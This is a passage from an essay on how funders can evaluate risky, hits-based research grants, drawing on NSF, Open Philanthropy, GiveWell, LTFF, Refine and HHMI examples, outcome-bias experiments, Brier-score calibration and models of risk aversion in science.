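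Wagner and Alexander think the success rate was too high for a programme that was supposed to take risks, and suggest the programme directors were still too cautious. The directors' spending supports that view, since they put only about 0.6% of the NSF's budget into these grants when the rules allowed up to 5%. But generous judges would also produce a high success rate. One way to check would be to have the same judges rate ordinary NSF grants. The evaluators had no control group, so they could not show that exploratory grants did any better than ordinary ones.

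Technopolis (2016) asked senior academics to compare the outputs of a UK scheme for unconventional social science with those of standard grants, without telling them which was which. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2021) compared its Transformative Research Awards with its Pioneer Awards, which also fund bold ideas. It found no significant difference in transformative potential, but warned that the samples were too small for firm conclusions.

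One of the NSF cases looks even better now than it did to the evaluators. In the 1990s, a researcher used a small grant to explore detecting DNA as it passes through a tiny pore. Nobody had yet proposed in a refereed journal that this could be used for sequencing. When SRI finished its work in 2009, this was an active and promising area of research, and companies now sell sequencers based on it. After 15 years, the evaluators could identify the success but could not yet tell how large it would be.

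### The 2017 plan to count hits

None of these studies shows whether hits-based philanthropy beats a more cautious approach. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Hurford (2017) offered $1,500 to anyone who could find out. One suggestion was to take the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up the value of their biggest hits, and divide the total by everything the foundations had spent.

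This design is clever because the evaluator has to include the cost of the failures but doesn't have to investigate them. If the foundations spent $20 billion and their five best grants were worth $60 billion, their grants as a whole were worth at least three times what they spent, provided the other grants did no serious harm. The hard part would be estimating what the best grants were worth and how much of that would have happened anyway.

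In March 2017 a volunteer took on the project, and Hurford raised the payment to $2,000 and changed the plan. The volunteer would compare five large foreign aid funders that took a hits-based approach with five that relied on proven programmes. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would pick two likely to have had the most impact and two likely to be average. Hurford and a colleague would then rank all 40 grants without knowing who had funded them.

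Hiding the funders' names was a good addition, but the new sample could no longer measure how often grants become hits, because the volunteer would choose half the grants for their apparent success. It would also miss any hit that began as a small grant, as the DNA sequencing work did.

Nobody completed the study in this form. In August 2017 Hurford wrote that there was too little data, because most foundations had no public digital grant records and the rest usually had none from before 2000. Funders can avoid repeating this problem by publishing the date, amount and purpose of every grant, including those that failed.

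### The LessWrong annual review

Many AI safety researchers post their work on LessWrong, a forum whose users review each year's posts at the end of the following year. Posts from 2019, for example, came up for review at the end of 2020. LessWrong's stated reason for the delay is that by then the initial hype has faded and any flaws have had time to surface.

Users write reviews and vote with a limited number of points, using a system called quadratic voting. The points needed for a vote rise faster than its strength, so people have to save their strongest votes for the posts they value most. This works better than an average rating in a field where a few successes carry most of the value, though a vote's strength is capped at 9.

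There is little evidence on how much the verdicts differ from readers' first reactions. LessWrong could find out by ranking each year's posts by their score after one month and again by their review votes, then looking at the posts that moved most. Similar rankings might mean that first impressions are reliable, or that people remember popular posts better and vote for what they remember.

If the rankings differed, the cause may be a change in who reads LessWrong rather than a change in readers' opinions of the posts. The site's audience has shifted heavily towards AI since 2022, so a good post on another subject could fall in the ranking without anyone finding a flaw in it. LessWrong could separate these effects by comparing the votes of people who voted on the post both times.

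A year is long enough for readers to find mistakes and for other researchers to try an idea, but it is often too short to learn whether the idea made an AI system safer. Forum users also may not know whether it did. If a company's engineers use a method from a post but never vote, the review will miss the method's most important effect.

### How long to wait

The value of research can take a long time to become clear. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 or more. Sherwin and Isenson noted that even highly applied work often took five to ten years to be used in a large system, and they did not question the value of undirected science over 50 years or longer. Unusual work is also often slow to be cited.

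Software can reach its users much faster than a missile part can, so these delays are probably too long for much of AI safety. The table shows how the delay affects a funder's ability to tell a 5% hit rate from a 10% one when a cohort of 20 projects has no visible hits. Half of the hits become visible within nine years in the slow case and within two years in the fast case. In each case, a hidden hit's chance of becoming visible stays the same from year to year.

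| Years since the projects | Hits visible, slow case | Odds shift towards 5%, slow case | Hits visible, fast case | Odds shift towards 5%, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1.1 to 1 | 29% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 21% | 1.2 to 1 | 65% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 9 | 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 96% | 2.8 to 1 |

A cohort without a hit after one year is almost no evidence against the programme, whether hits usually become visible quickly or slowly. After three years, it is moderate evidence if hits usually become visible quickly, but still very weak evidence if they don't. A funder therefore needs some idea of the usual delay before it can interpret a lack of hits.

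Waiting nine years isn't practical for a funder that has to decide about next year's cohort. By then the AI systems that this year's fellows studied will be long out of date. If advanced AI arrives before then, the answer may also come too late to be useful.

I think it's best to evaluate the same projects several times and ask a different question each time. After six months, an evaluator can check whether the fellows finished the work and whether the results hold up. After a year or two, she can check whether anyone else has used the work and whether it still works on the latest models. Effects on what companies and governments do may take five years or more to appear. The funder can base its renewal decisions on the early answers, then use the later ones to learn which early signs were reliable.

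Testing old work on new models is especially useful because it doesn't require waiting for the final outcome. If a method for detecting deception worked on the models of 2024 but fails on those of 2026, the funder has learned something about how long such methods last. The project may still have been worthwhile if it led to a better method, as Navaho contributed to other missiles. The evaluator can credit the project for this only if they know which later projects built on it.

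That information is easiest to collect while the work is going on. The Hindsight teams had to rely on old files and people's memories. The team that studied Minuteman II found companies happy to supply records of their contributions, while government laboratories often had new staff and poor records. Some laboratories may have lost credit because nobody could document their work. A funder could avoid this by asking its grantees every year which earlier work they had used, including work from failed projects.

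The funder should also fix the evaluation dates in advance. If someone can pick the most flattering of several years, an ordinary programme can look outstanding by luck. The same can happen when a funder relies on the most favourable of many reviews.

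## Comparing results with what was expected

A funder that sets its evaluation dates in advance can also write down what it expects to have happened by each one. Without that record, evaluators have to work out afterwards what the funder could reasonably have expected, and knowing the result distorts their judgement.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision twice, with other cases in between, once when told that the operation had succeeded and once when told that the man had died.

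The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and the instructions told students to judge the quality of the thinking. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9% of the time. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias.

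A student might suspect that a real doctor knew more than was in the description, so another experiment used simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, determined by a spin of a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each person saw only one outcome, as someone reviewing a grant would. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a bigger gap than in the original experiment. The bias also appeared among people who said outcomes should not count, so telling reviewers to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough.

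### When a result is evidence about the decision

Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the decision-maker knew. Evaluators of real grants usually don't, and Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be useful evidence in that situation. A bad result may suggest that the decision-maker ignored warning signs. Results can also help evaluators estimate the odds for similar decisions in future, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gives some idea of how many are red.

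Bronfman argues in *Rationality in Hindsight* that a result can be evidence of whether a judgement was sound even when the evaluator knows exactly what information the decision-maker had, because people can be unsure what their information supports. Suppose a basketball fan reads everything about a star player's contract and concludes, with some doubt, that the player will probably stay with his team. The player is more likely to stay if the evidence points that way than if the fan has misread it. If the player leaves, the fan has some reason to think the original judgement was a mistake, though reasonable predictions also fail.

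How strongly a project's result supports one forecast over another depends on the probability each forecast gave that result. Suppose a funder gives a project a 20% chance of success, while a critic who has read the same application gives it only 5%. Failure is 80% likely if the funder is right and 95% likely if the critic is right, so a failure shifts the odds towards the critic by a factor of only about 1.2, while a success shifts them towards the funder by a factor of 4. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should be 46% confident in the funder's after a failure and 80% confident in it after a success.

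Researchers have disagreed about whether this kind of reasoning is sound. In 1992 Hershey and Baron argued that research on judging by outcomes had failed to show that it was a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary fallacy is to argue that because good decisions lead to good results, a good result must come from a good decision. A good result doesn't prove that the decision was good, but it is evidence of a good decision if good results are more common after good decisions than after bad ones.

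### What to write down before the work starts

To make a fair comparison later, a funder needs to record a target, a probability and a reason.

The target should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether the project had met it by a given date. "The fellowship will improve our understanding of deception in AI" is too vague, because almost any result would meet it. A better target is "By December 2028, an AI company will be using a fellow's method for detecting deception." Specificity matters most for distant goals. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to study old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found many too vague to score.

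The probability the funder gave a result beforehand shows how surprised the funder should be by it. Words are a poor substitute, because a colleague who reads that success "seems likely" can't tell whether the writer means 55% or 90%.

Knowing the reason behind a forecast helps the funder decide what to learn from the result. Suppose the funder expected a company to adopt a method because the fellow's mentor worked there, but the company adopted it because a new law required such tests. The forecast came true, but the funder has learned little about whether having a mentor at a company helps research get used there.

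Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff can add predictions to the internal write-up for each grant, giving a probability, an event and a date. The write-up usually also includes the case for the grant and any reservations about it.

### Refine's score of 0 out of 5

The AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month programme for new AI alignment researchers, from August to October 2022. Refine's founder thought the field needed more people with very different approaches to the problem. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), published shortly before the programme began, attributed the lack of variety partly to the way newcomers usually learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions. Refine would instead use a generalist mentor who had no particular approach to pass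 on.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the founder described the target as creating researchers with "their own radically different agendas" and scored the result 0 out of 5. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from existing work. One was still developing a research bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

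All five participants said in a survey that they would highly recommend Refine and that it was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. An evaluator who had only the survey and the list of posts would probably have called the programme a success.

The plan did not include a probability of success, which makes the score harder to interpret. If the founder had expected each participant to have a 20% chance of success, a score of zero would happen about a third of the time, but at 80% it would be almost impossible. The founder also gave the score only a few weeks after the programme ended, which is very early to judge a new research agenda.

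Before the programme, five established researchers agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. The retrospective mentions both praise and criticism from alignment researchers, but it doesn't report the five researchers' verdicts separately. Those verdicts would have been a useful check on the founder's score, although few founders would score their own programme unfairly low.

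The founder blamed the result on not focusing hard enough on the target. Refine had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Refine should also have tried harder to select people who could generate their own ideas and cope with the strain of independent research. If this explanation is right, the result is weak evidence against the original idea about mentoring, because the participants may have shared many of the field's assumptions before they arrived.

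The founder then questioned the goal of creating new researchers, since it leaves them to work out what would solve the alignment problem. The founder wanted to work on that question directly. Conjecture had no plans for another cohort.

Abandoning a target after missing it can be a way to avoid admitting failure. Here the founder gave the score first and discussed the target separately, so a reader can accept the score without accepting the new priorities. Readers can also check the reasons for stopping against the earlier plan, in which the founder argued that MATS did not solve Refine's problem because it trained people for established agendas. After the programme, the founder gave MATS's success in expanding conceptual alignment research as one reason not to continue. The change of mind may have been reasonable, since MATS also seemed open to using some of Refine's ideas, but the founder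 still didn't expect MATS to reach people from very different backgrounds.

### A review of 23 Long-Term Future Fund grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Refine, supports work meant to improve the long-term future, including AI safety research. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 grants that the fund had made at least two years earlier, in two funding rounds.

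| Result | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. The review left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private, partly to spare the grantees, so other people can't check them.

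At least 11 of the 23 grants did as well as expected or better. The overall success rate depends on what happened to the six grants with very little public information.

| Assumption about the six unclear grants | As expected or better, by number | As expected or better, by money |
|---|---|---|
| All did worse than expected | 48% | 41% |
| Same success rate as the others | 65% | 63% |
| All did as expected or better | 74% | 76% |

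Including the five grants that Sempere left out would widen the range to 39% to 79% of grants. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which is below the lowest figure in the table, and did not explain the calculation.

The unclear grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so the search found the least information about some of the fund's larger grants. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but then followed up on some of the grants and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Emailing each grantee would have narrowed the range more than a longer search, but would also have made the review more expensive.

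### Why "better than expected" can hide a hit

The fund had not recorded a usable numerical forecast for each grant, so Sempere judged the grants by whether they had achieved their stated purpose or something similarly valuable. This is a reasonable way to compare a YouTube channel with a research project, but it doesn't measure how much either mattered.

Suppose a funder expects one grant to be worth 1 and another to be worth 100, and they turn out to be worth 2 and 60. The first exceeded expectations and the second fell short, but the second was worth 30 times as much. A funder judged against its own expectations can also improve its record just by expecting less.

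The top category, "more successful than expected", has no upper limit, so it would include both a grant that did slightly better than planned and one worth a thousand ordinary grants. The table would look the same even if all the fund's impact had come from one grant.

One of Sempere's two published examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this as better than expected, but said the important question was whether the videos led to more researchers, more donors or some wider change in society. Sempere could not tell whether they had, so the grant may have been a hit or a popular project with little effect.

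The word "expected" is ambiguous when most grants fail. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, which will probably achieve nothing. If it does achieve nothing, one evaluator could say that it went as expected, and another that it fell far short of its expected value.

Even a funder that estimates expected value perfectly could see most of its grants fall short of those estimates, because a few hits pull up the average. Sempere wondered whether a success rate of 30% to 40% meant the fund was taking the right amount of risk. It might, but only if the successes were large enough to make up for the failures, and the categories don't record how large the successes were.

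### Checking a funder's forecasts

Forecasts can show whether a funder's expectations are accurate. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a funder gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.14. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

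In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) applied this to Open Philanthropy's grants. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. They had marked 743 of these as true or false. The table combines Open Philanthropy's counts with the share of predictions that came true.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 44 | 11% |
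| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated, except when staff were more than 90% confident, a group of only eight predictions. In the online discussion of the study, a reader pointed out that events staff considered very unlikely had happened somewhat more often than predicted, and some groups of events they considered likely had happened less often. This suggests that staff were generally a little overconfident. Prieto agreed, and a simple statistical test supported the reader's view.

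The Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than always saying 50%. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being much help. If half of all grants succeed, saying 50% every time gives perfect calibration, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't, which statisticians call resolution. The Brier score combines the two:

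Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the share of all the events that happened. For Open Philanthropy, this was approximately 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250. The miscalibration was tiny, but the resolution was only about 15% of the maximum possible. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that this was because staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, without gathering much information. Prieto wasn't sure that spending more time on them would be worthwhile.

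The staff member who made a prediction usually scored it too, because they were in contact with the grantee. This makes it easy to score oneself generously in unclear cases without meaning to. Staff also chose what to predict, so they may have avoided the hardest questions. Of the predictions that were ready to score, 45% had no true-or-false verdict. Many were waiting for a decision on renewing the grant, while others were too vague or too much trouble to check. The unscored predictions may differ from the scored ones.

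One reader suggested having someone else read the write-up and choose the questions. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was testing this, but that good questions required a lot of background, staff had little time to provide it, and much of the information was confidential.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later said it would occasionally publish findings from its own forecasting, and gave the 2022 study as an example. It closed its fund for outside forecasting projects in March 2026, although it still supports some of this work through other funds. Its staff still often make predictions about their grants.

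GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health, published a similar check in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Of the 660 forecasts its researchers made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. Like Open Philanthropy's staff, the researchers were slightly overconfident. For example, among events given a 10–20% chance, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% happened.

GiveWell also found that it and its grantees often underestimated how long things would take. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that an estimate due by April 2023 would show a water treatment programme reaching a certain level of cost-effectiveness. By then, there was too little new data to update the estimate. GiveWell planned to repeat the review every year. It has also posted some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where outsiders can make predictions and criticise its reasoning.

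### Why accurate milestones don't prove that a funder can find hits

Open Philanthropy's published examples include predictions that a grantee would hire staff, expand into other European countries or impress a trusted expert. These outcomes are useful to know, since an organisation that can't hire anyone is unlikely to have much impact, but a grantee can meet every target and still achieve little. About half of the predictions covered two years or less and only 13% covered four years or more, while major successes can take longer to appear.

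A funder looking for hits needs to be accurate about small probabilities, and there is much less evidence on those. Staff gave a probability of 10% or less in only 44 of the scored predictions. These forecasts averaged 6%, and five of the events happened. The method Prieto used for the study's error bars gives a range of about 6% to 22% for the true rate, so staff could have been almost exactly right, or the events could have been more than three times as likely as they thought. Most of these events were probably not hits anyway.

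The Brier score also gives little penalty for large errors about rare events. If a type of project has a 1% chance of becoming a hit and a funder puts the chance at 5%, the funder will overestimate the expected value from hits fivefold. Yet its Brier score will be only 0.0016 worse on average than with the correct forecast, the same penalty as for forecasting 54% when the true chance is 50%. A funder could be badly wrong about every potential hit and still have an excellent score if it was good at predicting things like which projects would hire staff on time.

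Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, makes a more general objection to yes-or-no forecasts. He describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall would be much larger. Someone who graded only the trader's predictions would learn little about whether the bets made money.

The same problem arises when a funder predicts that a grant will be worth more than some amount *K*. The funder might estimate the value of such a success as *K* multiplied by the probability of exceeding *K*, but this leaves out how far the result may exceed *K*. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent *a* above 1, the correct figure is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the simple estimate, however high the funder sets *K*. The ratio is 3 if *a* is 1.5 and 6 if *a* is 1.2. For something like people's height, the ratio gets closer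 to 1 as *K* rises, so the simple estimate works well for extreme values.

Suppose two funders agree that a project has a 5% chance of being worth more than 100 ordinary ones. If one believes the tail exponent is 1.5 and the other believes it is 1.2, they should value that chance at 15 and 30 ordinary projects respectively. Their 5% forecasts would get the same Brier score whatever happened, although the second funder thinks the project is worth twice as much.

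Taleb argues that a good record of forecasting yes-or-no questions can be a sign of worse results in practice. This could be true of a funder that chose safe grants because they were easy to predict. But a funder can use forecasts to find out which staff exaggerate, as long as it doesn't reward staff for having the best score.

A funder could also ask staff for the chances that a grant will be worth at least 10, 100 and 1,000 typical grants. With a Pareto exponent of 1.2, each probability should be about one-sixteenth of the one before. Someone who answers 10%, 5% and 2% expects far more extreme results than the data on patents and startups support. The funder can notice this before it makes the grant.

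### Labelling risky grants in advance

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can use that expectation to excuse any failure. One proposal is for the funder to label high-risk grants when it makes them and pay an outside evaluator to check the results later. If evaluation cost 2% of spending, a fund that gave away $1 million a year could spend $60,000 reviewing three years of grants.

Suppose a funder makes 20 grants that it considers fairly safe, with an 80% chance of success each, and only ten succeed. If the estimates were right and the grants were independent, ten or fewer would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. But if the funder can later describe eight of the failures as bold experiments, its record on safe grants becomes ten successes out of 12, or 83%, and nothing seems wrong. If it had recorded which grants it considered safe when it made them, it would have to explain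 all ten failures.

A funder could excuse its failures by calling every grant high-risk. When it uses that label, it should therefore also state the probability of success, what would count as success and by what date. A funder that gives each of 100 projects a 10% chance is predicting about ten successes, and an evaluator can check whether they happened. The definition of success should include a minimum size, because ten minor successes would not make up for 90 failures.

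The evaluator should also follow up the ordinary grants. If the risky grants cost the same as the ordinary ones and produce no more value in total, the funder may be accepting extra failures for nothing. It would take many grants to establish this, for the same reasons that it is hard to compare two fellowships. The people judging the results should not know which grants were labelled risky, because they might judge those projects more leniently. The European Research Council's panels had the opposite problem, because they judged how risky projects had been after seeing the results.

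A label also shouldn't excuse every kind of failure. If a funder backs a risky theory and a good experiment shows that it is wrong, the funder took a reasonable risk and lost. If the researchers never run the experiment because they couldn't hire anyone, the theory is still untested. Refine's founder described something closer to the second case, in which recruiting from the usual places had made unusual research agendas less likely from the start. The written reason for a grant helps an evaluator tell these cases apart because it shows which uncertainty the funder was paying to resolve.

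## How being evaluated changes research and what funders disclose

Evaluators often see only the results of a failed project, not whether the researchers tested the idea properly. Researchers know this when they choose what to work on, so how a funder judges finished work affects which projects they propose.

### Why paying for results favours safe projects

Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a paper worth 1, and a risky project has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 10. The risky project is worth more than twice as much on average, 2 compared with 0.9. But a researcher who finishes one project every few years completes too few to rely on the average. Economists often assume that each extra dollar matters less than the last, for example by treating satisfaction as the square root of pay. If pay equals the value of the result, the safe project gives an average satisfaction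 of 0.9 × √1 = 0.9 and the risky one gives 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, so the researcher will choose the safe one.

| What everyone works on | Pay | Average output | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | By results | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Risky projects | By results | 2 | 0.63 |
| Risky projects | Equal shares of the total | 2 | 1.41 |

Researchers would be happiest with risky projects and equal pay. But if nobody can see who is working, guaranteed pay gives them no reason to work hard.

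Gross and Bergstrom (2024) model this problem in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*. Each scientist chooses a level of risk *r* and of effort *e*, both between 0 and 1. In their main example, the chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), and publishable results are worth *r* on average. Average output is therefore *er*(1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 when *e* = 1 and *r* = 0.5. A scientist gains satisfaction equal to the square root of their pay and loses 0.1*e*² through effort. The community can pay out only as much as it produces.

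If the community could see effort, it would give everyone a reward of 0.25 whatever they found, and each scientist would end up with √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. Since it can't, it has to give larger rewards to scientists who publish than to those who don't. This makes people work, but it also penalises anyone whose risky project fails. Much larger rewards for the best results would make risk attractive again, but would leave scientists' livelihoods more dependent on luck. Scientists largely set their own rewards, through hiring and prestige, so they settle for a compromise in which they take less risk and work less hard than would be best for science. Output falls by 19%, to about 0.203.

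Gross and Bergstrom prove that scientists take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publication. They give an example, but no proof, for the more realistic case in which effort also improves the quality of the result. The model also gives each scientist a single project, while real researchers can combine risky projects with safe ones and often get something useful from a failed project. The 19% figure is therefore not an estimate for real science.

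The most useful finding for funders is that the problem disappears in the model if the community can observe effort, even if it can't observe risk. A fellowship can observe effort more easily than the scientific community as a whole, because a mentor who follows the work closely can see whether a fellow worked hard on an idea that failed. Judging by the MATS survey, though, many mentors don't follow the work that closely.

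Bigger rewards for risky successes are another possible remedy. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates scientific communities over many rounds and finds that risk-taking is more likely to spread when its successes are rewarded more. It also raises the question of how to identify which research was risky. Existing prizes may already provide some of these rewards. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had used unusual research strategies more often than other scientists. But this comparison doesn't show how many people took similar risks and won nothing.

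Rewarding striking results can also make research less reliable. In *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, Higginson and Munafò (2016) model researchers who want to maximise their publication record. These researchers do best by running many small studies, each with only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect, and about half of the studies they publish reach wrong conclusions.

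A funder that counts exciting findings would prefer a researcher who runs several small studies to one who uses the same amount of data for a single large study. Suppose one in five hypotheses is true, and a study of a false one has a 5% chance of a positive result. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs about six times as much data as one with a 20% chance. On average, the large study produces 0.2 positive results, of which a fifth are false, while six small studies produce 0.48, of which half are false.

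### The case for tolerating early failure

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how to pay people who must choose between a familiar method and an untested one. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, or useless. The first attempt with the new method therefore has a 45% chance of success, slightly less than the familiar method's. But a success shows that the new method is good, so the researcher can keep using it, and after a failure she can go back to the familiar one. Over two attempts, this plan produces 1.13 successes on average, compared with 1 from using the familiar method twice.

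A funder that sees only the results can still learn something from their order.

| First result, then second | Familiar method twice | New method, dropped after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 40.5% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 4.5% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 27.5% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 27.5% |

In Manso's model, a researcher who plays safe is more than five times as likely to succeed and then fail as one who tries a new method. The best contract for encouraging exploration therefore pays nothing for an early success on its own. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. If the new method is risky enough, someone who fails twice may earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

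Manso doesn't recommend tolerating every failure, because the threat of dismissal discourages laziness even though it also pushes people towards familiar methods. Either effect can be larger. The funder also has to commit itself for both periods. If it can offer only one period at a time, encouraging exploration costs more and is sometimes impossible. A three-month fellowship whose extension depends on early results is close to the arrangement Manso warns about.

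Some experimental evidence supports this. Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand under different pay schemes. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended with the stand in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on ordinary performance pay. However, a short game with a best answer is much simpler than research.

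Saying that failure is acceptable may not be enough. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new ideas and gave the team running the tests a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of its experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the team was still trying to win the bank over: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Executives considered raising the target to 40%, but the team probably avoided failures because it expected them to hurt its reputation, and the target did not change that expectation.

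### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US funder of biomedical research, comes fairly close to Manso's ideal. It funds people instead of specific projects, and its first review is lenient. It renews more than 80% of appointments and gives the researchers it drops two years of funding to wind down. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) support a particular project for a shorter time, and renewal is harder.

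In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records looked most like those of the HHMI scientists. By their preferred estimates, the appointment led to 39% more papers overall and 96% more among the 1% most cited. It also led to 35% more "flops", papers that did less well than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment. HHMI scientists also took up more new topics.

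Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as a sign that the scientists took more risks, since a programme that only picked brilliant people should produce fewer flops. But with 39% more papers, we would expect about 39% more flops even if nobody changed how they worked. The share of papers that flopped stayed about the same, while the share among the most cited rose by roughly 40%. That looks more like better research than riskier research, although the changes in topic suggest some exploration.

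The larger doubt is whether the two groups were comparable. The science blog Nintil notes that HHMI scientists already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers on average as the other group before their appointment, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. That is a much smaller change than the headline figure suggests. Weighting can correct for differences in publications, funding or age, but HHMI also interviews candidates. The statistical model explained only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment, so the committee may have seen promise that the model did not capture.

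Nintil also suggests that some of the prize winners who resembled HHMI scientists had been lucky up to then. Their later decline would make HHMI look better even if its money made no difference. A simpler estimate in the same paper puts the increase in top papers at 43%, and it is less vulnerable to differences in trend before the appointment. That would still be a large effect for a funder looking for hits. But HHMI scientists received generous funding as well as more time and freedom, so the comparison can't show whether tolerance of failure caused the increase.

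How successful the NIH's Pioneer Awards look, which give researchers five years of flexible funding, depends on the measure used. According to Nintil, an evaluation of the first 35 awards found that the same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. But the Pioneers' most cited papers did better than the most cited papers from the ordinary grants. About 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued at least part of their idea anyway, so some of the Pioneers would presumably have done the same without the award.

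This seems to conflict with the advice to fund many small pilots and stop the unpromising ones. Nintil discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which that strategy produces the most breakthroughs, but objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Researchers who expect a funder to end slow projects may never propose them. A funder can avoid much of the conflict by stopping the project but continuing to support the researcher, so that she doesn't lose her job for reporting failure honestly.

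### Open Philanthropy's lighter check-ins

When Open Philanthropy began making grants, it expected to review each one in depth and publish the results. By 2018 it had found that holding grantees to account for each grant was of limited use, because most hits-based grants are long shots (Davis 2018, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*). Staff would instead call each grantee informally about every six months and record three kinds of information.

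| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Update | News that raises or lowers the expected impact of a grant |
| Lesson | A change in how the investigator thinks about giving |
| Impact | A major milestone that has probably made the world better or worse |

Lessons from grants are supposed to be rare. For example, Davis says the failure of a grant with a 50% chance of working shouldn't necessarily change anyone's mind. One grant that did lead to a lesson funded a programme to help Haitian farmers do seasonal work in the United States. The programme placed 58 farmers when the goal was 150, because US farms were less interested than expected and visas were harder to get. Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant. Two of the farms then secured 59 visas for Haitian farmers on their own, so the programme may have been more successful than it looked when the grant ended.

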